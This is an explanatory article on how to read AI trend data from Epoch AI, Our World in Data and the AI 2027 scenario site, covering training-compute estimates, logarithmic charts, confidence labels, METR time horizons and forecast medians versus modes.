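# Interactive data explorers and scenario websites for teaching AI trends and forecasts

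## What these sites show and the terms needed to read them

Interactive data explorers and scenario websites are free online publications that show how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is developing and where it might lead. A data explorer is a public database with charts that visitors can filter, rescale and download; Epoch AI runs one. An explanatory data publication, such as Our World in Data, pairs charts with articles for general readers. A scenario site, such as AI 2027, launched in April 2025, describes one possible future in detail. All three use the same small vocabulary and much of the same data.

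### Who runs the sites

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute. According to its *Making sense of AI*, it began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on hundreds of machine-learning models, and it became an organisation after a successful 2022 paper on trends in computing. Its stated aim is to help people understand AI "from a neutral perspective and grounded in the best possible evidence". Donors fund it, and it takes commissions from companies and governments. The licence in its *Data on AI Models* (2025) allows anyone to reuse its database with credit.

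Our World in Data covers more than 120 topics, from poverty to climate change, in over 14,000 interactive charts. According to its *About* page, researchers at the University of Oxford contribute the content, and a nonprofit, the Global Change Data Lab, owns and maintains the site. In the site's *Artificial Intelligence*, the editors object that a small group of entrepreneurs and engineers now decides how the technology develops, and they cover AI because they want the public to be more involved.

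*AI 2027* comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, to two alternative endings. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say their goal is predictive accuracy and that they are not recommending the events they describe. The AI Futures Project offers $100 for finding an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario (*About Us*).

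### Compute, multiples and doubling times

All three sites show training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* uses FLOP. An earlier version of the chart, *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025), used petaFLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP each), so the same model can appear with very different numbers in the two versions.

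FLOP measures an amount of computation and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers quote. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Dean (2025) puts the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so one H100 running at full speed would need about 630 years to train it.

The amounts of computation used to train different models vary too widely to compare easily on an ordinary axis. Kokotajlo and colleagues show three training runs together: GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, and Agent-1, a fictional model in their scenario, at 4 × 10²⁷. If Agent-1's bar were ten centimetres tall, GPT-4's would be half a millimetre and GPT-3's would be invisible. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal multiples, so all three values are readable and steady exponential growth becomes a straight line.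 It also makes large differences look modest. On this scale, the step from GPT-4 to Agent-1 is only about a quarter longer than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though it adds about 200 times as much computation.

Growth on a logarithmic chart can be written as a yearly multiple, in orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, or as a doubling time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard of headline figures, has a switch between the three. Since 2020, the training compute of frontier language models, those among the largest when they came out, has grown 5 times a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and log₁₀ 5 = 0.699, so this growth is about 0.7 OOMs a year. A doubling is log₁₀ 2 = 0.301 OOMs, so the doubling time is 0.301 ÷ 0.699 = 0.431 years, or 5.2 months.

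| Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49× | 0.17 | 1.7 years | 7× | AI chip performance per dollar |
| 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months | 98× | Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter |
| 4× | 0.60 | 6 months | 1,024× | Training compute, low end of Epoch AI's range |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 3,125× | Training compute, central figure |
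| 6× | 0.78 | 4.6 months | 7,776× | Training compute, high end of Epoch AI's range |

Not every trend on the dashboard has a doubling time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, has lately risen linearly rather than exponentially, by 14 points a year.

### Ranges and time horizons

Epoch AI calls the range of 4 to 6 in the table a 90% confidence interval. In the textbook sense, such an interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 90% of repeated samples. Because the difference between 4 and 6 compounds, the high end is almost eight times the low end after five years.

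Epoch AI also uses "90% confidence interval" more loosely, for ranges that its staff set by judgment. They give individual models one of three labels according to how good their sources are: "confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" a factor of 10, and "speculative" a factor of 31. A "speculative" figure could be 31 times too high or too low, so its range spans a factor of nearly a thousand. Our World in Data reprints these labels, but nobody can check how often the ranges hold until developers disclose the true values.

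Capability is measured in different units from compute, and the one forecasters use most is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run an AI system on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the AI's chance of success to how long a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success.

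A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long the task would take a person. The AI usually finishes several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly software work. By November 2026, the best models had horizons of about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

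Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten and look identical on a chart with a logarithmic axis. METR also treats the human times as exactly known. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for their uncertainty, the intervals around the horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time hardly changed, so readers can trust the slope of the trend line more than the height of any point on it.

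### Median and mode

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches some milestone. Two summaries of it are in common use: the median, which is the date with equal probability on either side, and the mode, which is the single most likely date. For a symmetrical bell curve they coincide. For AI dates they usually do not, because the milestone cannot arrive before today but could arrive decades from now, or never. Take a forecast from 2025 with these made-up numbers:

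| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 13% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 22% | 77% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 92% |
| Later or never | 8% | 100% |

2027 has the highest probability of any single year, so it is the mode. The running total first passes 50% in 2030, so 2030 is the median. Someone who holds this forecast can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year and also put the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 at one in four.

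The real forecasts behind AI 2027 also have a longer tail on the late side. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's overall median was 2030, with an 80% range that starts four years earlier, in 2026, and ends more than twenty years later, beyond 2050. Many of the inputs are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The mode of a lognormal distribution equals the median times e^(−σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. For one step, the gain in cost and speed, Lifland gave an 80% range of 1 to 48 months, which implies a σ of about 1.5, a median of 6.9 months and a mode of about three weeks.

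The distinction between median and mode has caused confusion, and the AI 2027 team contributed to it. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing, but they kept the story's dates because 2027 was still his mode and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "because it would be annoying to change". The team added a note on the distinction to the site only in November 2025. Asked about the dates in an interview for AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged that one could debate whether "most likely" meant the median or the mode.

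Newspapers including the *Guardian* and the *Independent* then compared the old mode, 2027, with a newer median. The AI Futures Project wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct this mistake. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of two to three years. Subtracting 2027 from the new median makes the delay look like nearly four years.

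### Measurement, estimate, extrapolation, scenario

The bars for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Agent-1 have the same unit and style, but they represent different kinds of claim. OpenAI published the figure for GPT-3. It never published one for GPT-4, so that bar shows an outside estimate. The figure for Agent-1 was written for a fictional scenario.

A measurement records something observed, such as whether an AI system passed a test or how many minutes an engineer took to complete it. A developer's report of its own training compute is close to a measurement, if one trusts the developer. An estimate is an inferred value for something that no outsider has observed, such as training compute inferred from a leaked count of chips. Our World in Data lets visitors colour its chart by whether a figure was "reported by the developer" or "estimated by Epoch AI". The distinction is not always this clear. METR calls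 its time horizons measurements, but only the task results and most of the human times were measured, and the horizon itself is calculated from a fitted curve.

An extrapolation extends a past pattern beyond the data. Epoch AI's dashboard gives past growth rates for computing and cost, then extrapolates in the same paragraph by saying that the trends "appear set to continue through 2030". Epoch AI's older *Training compute of frontier AI models* extrapolates more explicitly, proposing past growth of 4 to 5 times a year as a baseline for the future, before any allowance for bottlenecks or speed-ups. In the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI 2027 team writes that a straight line "is a great place for a forecast to start".

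A scenario adds events, decisions and reactions that no trend line contains, but it can also include extrapolations. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* explains in a box that its story up to the end of 2026 relies heavily on extending straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores, and that events become much harder to predict from 2027, when AI speeds up AI research. Its charts look equally precise for both periods.

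### Where the numbers come from

These sites often share data, so a learner who compares a number across them may not be getting an independent check. Our World in Data takes its figures on AI models from Epoch AI, most recently on 26 November 2026, along with the definitions and confidence labels. It then processes the data, for example by sorting Epoch AI's several methods into "reported" and "estimated". If Epoch AI has misjudged a model's training compute, both sites' charts are wrong by the same amount.

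Epoch AI copies its time horizon data from METR, as it states in *METR Time Horizons*. The introduction there wrongly describes a model's score as the longest task it can complete. The correct definition, which uses a 50% success threshold, appears further down. METR also revises its numbers. It did so in March 2026 after finding a statistical mistake, which remains in older copies of the data.

The AI Futures Project draws on both METR and Epoch AI. Lifland and Jurkovic extended METR's trend to reach their forecast dates. Dean projected chip efficiency from Epoch AI's historical rate of 1.35 times a year, then compared his estimates of who owned how many chips with Epoch AI's ranges. The project's later forecasting model uses METR's horizons and Epoch AI's ECI.

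This matters most when several methods seem to confirm each other. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates in three ways when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would give up its human software engineers to keep. The three methods extrapolate time horizons, coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers) and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three "independently" gave about the same date, and took this as some reason for more confidence. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results, but the methods are still connected. The revenue method relies on the ECI, the growth rate for uplift includes a correction based on an ECI trend, all three methods feed one model, and one person chose the inputs. The authors also concede that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. The agreement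 is therefore some evidence for the date, but much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate studies would be.

Forecasters can also disagree when they use the same data. In April 2025, Lifland, Jurkovic and a group of professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, using much the same evidence about AI progress. Their medians were 2030, 2028 and 2033, respectively.

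## Epoch AI's model explorer: how training compute is estimated and plotted

Epoch AI's model explorer is an interactive chart of the institute's database of AI models. In late November 2026 the database held 3,731 models, the oldest from 1950. In the explorer's main view, each model is a point, with its release date on the horizontal axis and its training compute on a logarithmic vertical axis. Developers often do not publish a model's total training compute, so Epoch AI's staff estimate it from evidence that ranges from a detailed technical paper to a chief executive's remark about what the model cost.

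### Two estimates for Llama 2-70B

Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, is one of the best-documented recent models. Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the database's fields, uses it as its example throughout. Meta's paper gave enough detail for two separate estimates of the model's training compute.

One estimate starts from the hardware. Meta spent 1,720,320 chip-hours on the model, using Nvidia's A100 chips. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second in the number format Meta used. In a long training run, chips fall well short of their peak speed because they wait for memory and for each other. The fraction of peak speed that they achieve is the utilization, and Epoch AI assumed 40%:

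1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The other estimate ignores the chips and counts the arithmetic that the model requires. Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Meta trained it once through 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens × 1 epoch = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

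The two estimates differ by 9%. The database records 8.1 × 10²³, about halfway between them, and the chart plots this value against the release date. If a factor of ten takes up two centimetres of the vertical axis, the estimates are less than a millimetre apart. The record also lists a utilization of 42%. Working backwards from 8.1 × 10²³ gives the same figure, so it probably isn't a separate measurement.

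The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations training requires per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then runs backwards through the network to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Every further epoch, or pass through the data, repeats these operations. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their network for each token, so only the parameters active for that token count.

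The formula is a shortcut for counting operations layer by layer. Epoch AI's *Estimation* does the full count for the original transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Applying the formula to all 213 million of the model's parameters gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, over a third more. The excess comes mainly from about 60 million parameters in tables that convert words into numbers. The model looks these values up and does almost no arithmetic with them.

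When a developer publishes a total, Epoch AI enters it directly. Otherwise it prefers to count operations rather than use the hardware method, because counting needs no assumption about utilization. It counts 16-bit and 32-bit operations equally, although 16-bit operations use fewer computing resources.

### ImageGPT, with less to go on

For ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020, OpenAI's blog post supplied one useful fact. Training the version called iGPT-L took "roughly 2500 V100-days", which could mean 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips for one day or 250 chips for ten. The post did not mention the number format, which determines a chip's peak speed. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers because a major company had trained the model in 2020. In that format a V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second. With an assumed utilization of 30%, the estimate is:

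2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI supplied only the first number, and rounded it. Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% utilization, and at 50% the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²². An error of that size would move the plotted point by less than a quarter of an order of magnitude.

A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error in the compute estimate. The MedBERT paper reports that the medical model was trained for a week on one V100 GPU, but not which format was used. Epoch AI estimates that this omission alone could change the result by a factor of four. It now uses a language model to help classify number formats, and on a test set of 192 models the error rate was 4%.

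Even the usual range for utilization is a matter of judgment. The database usually assumes 30% to 50%, but Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15% to 35% for the main training runs of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. They chose a lower range because the companies' H800 chips have the same peak speed as the H100 but less memory and network bandwidth. Applying the usual range to those chips would overestimate the compute.

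### Working backwards from benchmark scores

For many commercial models, nobody outside the company knows the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the number of chips. Epoch AI sometimes infers the training compute of these models from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the commercial model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks.

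Epoch AI tested the method on models whose training compute it knew, hiding those figures and estimating them from the models' scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For the largest Llama 3 model, the method estimated 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the true figure was 3.8 × 10²⁵. It did worse on DeepSeek-V2, estimating 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

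These tests could only use models with known compute, and the method may be less accurate for others. Developers keep getting better performance from the same amount of compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute of a newer one. Epoch AI declined to use the method on Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while answering and can score higher than their training compute would suggest. The method is therefore hardest to use on the newest models, which are also the ones developers disclose the least about.

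Estimates made this way should not be used in a chart that relates compute to benchmark scores. Suppose the fitted curve pairs a score of 60% with 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI uses it to estimate the compute of an undisclosed model that scores 60%. If a student then plots score against compute, the model falls exactly on the curve because its compute was read off that curve. Twenty such models would make the relationship look much tighter without adding any evidence for it. Switching to a different benchmark would not fully solve the problem, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI warns against this use, and its database has a field for the estimation method that lets users remove the affected models, though a student who sees only the chart has no reason to look for it.

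### Confidence labels and the question mark

According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the confidence labels have represented 90% ranges since June 2024. The label depends on how much the staff had to assume.

| Label | 90% range | What usually earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 either way (about 0.5 OOMs) | A reported figure, or an estimate that assumes only an ordinary utilization |
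| Likely | A factor of 10 either way (1 OOM) | A missing detail that could change the result several times over, such as MedBERT's number format |
| Speculative | A factor of about 31 either way (about 1.5 OOMs) | Plausible ranges for training time and hardware that the developer never reported |

Epoch AI's example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4. Its figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Taken literally, the "speculative" label gives GPT-4 a range from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The low end is below Llama 2-70B, and the high end is above every training run that Epoch AI has estimated. The staff surely know more about GPT-4 than this range implies. With only three labels, many models get a range wider or narrower than the evidence warrants. In a mid-2025 list of the largest models, Epoch AI called the same GPT-4 figure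 "low-precision" and kept "speculative" for weaker cases.

The label covers training compute, parameters and dataset size, and describes whichever is the most uncertain. That is usually compute, but if a developer published a model's compute and others have to guess its dataset size, the model could be labeled speculative even though its compute figure is sound.

On the graph, Epoch AI marks speculative models with a small question mark, "to alert users not to treat this data as very precise". The graph doesn't distinguish "likely" from "confident" models in this way, so a learner may reasonably assume that every point without a question mark is reliable. Suppose two "likely" models are plotted at 1 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on the logarithmic axis, there is about a one in five chance that the model plotted lower used more compute.

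The icon also doesn't show how large the uncertainty is. A reader who hasn't seen the explanation might guess that a question mark means plus or minus 20% or 50%, far less than the real range. The FAQ on the explorer page gives the factors for all three labels (rounding the last to 30), but a screenshot in a slide deck or news article doesn't include the FAQ.

These ranges matter most when comparing individual models. In a trend line through hundreds of points, independent errors largely cancel, but errors shared by many models can still shift the line. If the utilization Epoch AI usually assumes were too high for all recent models, the recent end of the line would also be too high.

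### What one point leaves out

Each point represents the training of one released model, but companies also use computing to run experiments, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with companies' total spending on computing for research and development. The final runs accounted for 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The figures for the two Chinese companies use spending that they disclosed before going public, while OpenAI's is an outside estimate. All three have wide error bars and measure money rather than operations. Still, the height of a point understates the computation needed to develop a model from scratch, probably by several times.

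### Which models get in

The explorer can show the whole database or a subset of it. Epoch AI's *Downloads* recommends notable models for data analysis. In November 2026 there were 1,128 of them, 30% of the database. The tests are in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, and a model needs to pass only one:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
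- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time, usually on a recognised benchmark;
- comparable historical importance;
- comparable notability for another reason, at the discretion of the staff.

The explorer page still puts the citation test at 1,000, which is probably left over from an earlier version of the rules.

Every model in the database must also have learned from data. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator qualifies on historical grounds because it was one of the first machines with a neural network that learned. A related theoretical work does not qualify because it did not involve training a model. When a developer releases several sizes of the same model, Epoch AI prefers the one that used the most compute.

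These rules affect what a chart of training compute can show. The cost test in effect admits models for using a lot of compute. Because few early models cost a million dollars, it adds large models mainly to recent years, which probably makes the trend somewhat steeper. Smaller recent models often fail all the tests. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. Models that a company keeps secret never appear in the chart.

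Coverage is also uneven over time. In June 2026 the database had 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years. The staff took most of the early ones from textbooks and reviews and did not search systematically, which partly explains why the left side of the chart is so empty. The right side may be missing recent models, because Epoch AI generally adds major ones within two weeks but can take months to add less prominent ones.

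### Models with no estimate

A model can appear in a chart of compute only if it has a compute value. Epoch AI has one for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38%. The share is higher among notable models. Of the 70 notable base models from 2023, not counting further-trained versions of other models, 44 had a value.

The best count for leading models comes from mid-2025, when Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had been trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It gave no figure for eight of them, four from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and the video generator Sora) and four from Google (Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of the video generator Veo). Epoch AI included these eight because they outperformed models known to have used about that much compute and because their developers had enough chips. Of the 25 figures it gave, it credited only one, for Inflection-2, directly to the developer's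 announcement. It based the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on benchmark scores, supported by a comment from Anthropic's chief executive that training had cost "a few $10M's". Epoch AI could not tell whether another 22 models belonged on the list.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey that takes its figures on models from Epoch AI, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. The more reliable estimation methods need these details. The report also cautions against comparing the compute of recent American and Chinese models, because the American developers have not reported theirs.

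The effect is visible at the top of the chart. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs had kept growing five times a year, the central rate on Epoch AI's trends page, the record would have been more than six times higher by then. Either growth slowed, or larger runs took place that outsiders could not estimate. The chart looks the same in both cases, so learners can't tell from a flat top edge whether growth slowed.

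### What counts as a frontier model

Epoch AI's frontier subset consists of models that ranked in the top five by training compute when they were released. In November 2026, it covered 138 models. Epoch AI still used the top ten in late July 2026 but had switched to the top five by early October, and its explorer, download page and field guide all now use the new rule. A chart from 2025 may therefore define the frontier differently from one made today.

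A stricter rule puts the trend line higher on the chart, because it leaves out the smaller models. The slope hardly changes. In its 2024 analysis of compute trends, Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, using models released between 2010 and May 2024:

| Rule for "frontier" | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 at release | 5.32× | 4.85–5.76 |
| Top 10 at release | 5.27× | 4.83–5.67 |
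| Top 20 at release | 5.43× | 5.00–5.89 |
| Epoch AI's rule from 2022 | 3.7× | 3.4–4.0 |

The difference between the top-5 and top-10 slopes adds up to about 5% after five years. Epoch AI also found no statistically significant difference between the top 5, 10 and 15 in a separate analysis of models since 2018.

The kind of selection rule affects the slope far more than the cut-off does. The 2022 rule selected models that stood well above the average for a two-year window, and its slope gives about a sixth as much growth over five years as the top-5 slope. Epoch AI dropped the 2022 rule because it was more sensitive to outliers and to models with little compute.

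A fixed threshold distorts the slope even more. The explorer's large-scale subset contains models above 10²³ FLOP, whatever their date. In 2020 only a record-sized model could pass that threshold, but by 2025 quite ordinary ones did. The threshold therefore removes small models from the early years and keeps mid-sized ones from later years, which flattens the line. For models since 2018, *Historical Baseline*, a small independent analysis of Epoch AI's data, found growth of 6 times a year with a top-10 rule and 2 times a year with the fixed threshold. The large-scale subset is useful for counting models that pass a regulatory threshold, but a visitor who fits a trend line to it will badly underestimate growth.

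Individual models can also change the estimated growth rate. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind game-playing systems, used enormous amounts of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. Epoch AI estimated that compute at the frontier had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since about 2018 without these two models and 3.3 with them, because they raise the starting point. Leaving them out is defensible, since they have little in common with language models, but the effect of two points out of a few dozen is a reason to doubt the second digit of a growth rate.

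Epoch AI can only rank models that have a compute estimate, so missing estimates also complicate the frontier. If outsiders cannot estimate the training compute of one of the world's five largest models, that model is left out of the ranking and a smaller one may take its place.

### Using the controls

Visitors to the explorer can choose what each axis shows, filter the models, fit a regression line and set the width of the interval around the line. They can also switch from the graph to a table or download the data.

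The explorer can only plot models that have a value for the chosen axis, so changing an axis also changes which models appear. The database has parameter counts for 2,377 models, training compute for 1,429, training power draw for 783 and training cost for 225. A student who switches from parameters to cost loses about nine in ten of the models, and those left are not a random sample.

Filtering the data can change a trend's slope for reasons that have little to do with the pace of the field. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between 2017 and 2024, roughly twice the rate for notable models in general. Language models started small and caught up with the largest systems around 2020. Since then, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year. A learner who filters by language and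 extends the line would be assuming that language models are still catching up.

The slope of the regression line gives the yearly growth multiple, and the width setting controls the confidence level of the interval around the line. A 90% interval is about 2.4 times as wide as a 50% one if the uncertainty follows a bell curve. Both are based on the same data, so choosing the narrower interval doesn't make the estimate more precise. Many individual models lie outside even the 90% interval, because it shows where the trend line might be, not where the next model will land.

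In its published analyses, Epoch AI produces such intervals by drawing models at random from its data, with repeats, and refitting the line hundreds of times. The procedure takes each recorded compute value as given, so it does not directly use the factors of 3, 10 and 31. Independent errors still widen the band because they scatter the points, but an error shared by all the recent models would tilt the line without widening the band.

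Visitors have to open a model's record to see where a value came from. The notes field shows how staff calculated it. For Llama 2-70B, the notes include the chip-hours, the assumed 40% and both results. Only 1,690 models, fewer than half of those in the database, have such notes.

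## Epoch AI's trends page: how data points become growth rates and projections

The trends page summarizes Epoch AI's databases in a few headline figures, most of them growth rates. As updated on 5 November 2026, the page has six cards at the top. The switch between units of growth affects only the three exponential trends.

| Card | Figure | Start date or scope |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× a year | Since 2020 |
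| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× a year | Since 2024 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× a year | Since 2023 |
| Capability of the best models | 14 ECI points a year | Since September 2024 |
| Largest known AI data centre | Equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips | SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis |
| Time to build a gigawatt data centre | 2.1 years | Large US sites |

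The text below the cards attributes the growth in training compute to developers running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips. Training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes.

### From points to a rate

The yearly multiples come from the slopes of lines through points on a logarithmic axis, while the ECI's 14 points a year is the slope of a line through the scores themselves. In an analysis of chip sales from January 2026, Epoch AI used the simplest version, a log-linear regression. It takes the logarithm of the computing power sold each quarter and finds the straight line with the smallest total squared distance from the points:

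log₁₀(computing power) = a + b × years

The yearly multiple is 10ᵇ. For chip sales since 2022, b was about 0.52, so the multiple was 3.3. The uncertainty in b gave a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

A reader without the data might instead calculate growth from the first and last points on the chart, but this is risky because one bad estimate can double the apparent rate. Suppose the chart shows growth of 5 times a year for five years, which is a 3,125-fold rise, but the last estimate is 30 times too high. An error of that size is about the limit of Epoch AI's "speculative" label for a single model. The true rise is then 3,125 ÷ 30, or about 104-fold, which is only 2.5 times a year.

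A regression over many models is much less sensitive to one error. Suppose 51 models came out at even intervals over the same five years, all exactly on a trend of 5 times a year. Dividing the last value by 30 lowers the fitted rate only to 4.6 times a year, because the other 50 points are still on the original line. An error changes the slope most when it is near either end of the period, while the same error in the model at the exact middle would shift the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

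### Start dates and subsets

Regression doesn't settle which points belong on the chart. In its 2024 study of training compute, Epoch AI fitted many lines to one database and got rates from about 3 to 10 times a year:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2× | 2.7–3.8 |
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
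| All notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8 |
| Top 10 at release | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9× | 5.9–8.0 |
| Top 10 language models at release | June 2017 to May 2024 | 10.0× | 8.3–12.0 |
| Top 10 language models at release | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |

The February 2022 row has a central rate close to the one for the whole period, but its interval is so wide that it is nearly useless for projection. Over five years, the low end gives an eightfold rise and the high end a 230,000-fold rise. In the last two rows, an earlier start date that includes the years when language models were still catching up doubles the yearly multiple. The trends page uses the later start.

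To check its recommended rate of 4 to 5 times a year, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3 in 2020 to Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023. The projections were 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on either side of the estimated 5 × 10²⁵. This is a weak test because the data behind the recommended rate already included Gemini Ultra. A fairer test uses the rates a forecaster would have had in June 2020, which the table gives as 3.2 and 6.9 times a year. These lead to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost three times too low, and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than five times too high.

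The chip figure has also changed with its start date. In January 2026, Epoch AI measured sales since 2022 and put the doubling time at 7 months. By October, it was measuring from 2024 and the doubling time was 9 months. The newer trend line leaves out 2023, when sales grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over five years, the January rate would multiply the computing power added each year by 390, and the October rate would multiply it by 98. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant sign of this, and the apparent slowdown may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

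A single growth rate can also hide uneven progress. Chip performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The card's rate of 49% a year is an average over both periods, and few quarters had growth close to it.

### What the capabilities index measures

The ECI card is the hardest to interpret, because its unit has no meaning outside the index. Individual benchmarks stop being informative once the best models score near 100%, so a chart of any one of them flattens after a year or two. Epoch AI gets around this by combining many benchmarks, old and new, on one scale. It gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

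expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all the model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together. Models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one link the two, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get an index score.

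The fit determines only the relative positions of the models, so Epoch AI chose the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It could just as well have put them 10 points apart, and the best models would then be gaining 7 points a year instead of 14. A model that scores 150 is therefore not 15% more capable than one that scores 130, and the scale has no maximum. Equal differences are meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but they may not have equal practical effects. When the index launched in October 2025, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every four months.

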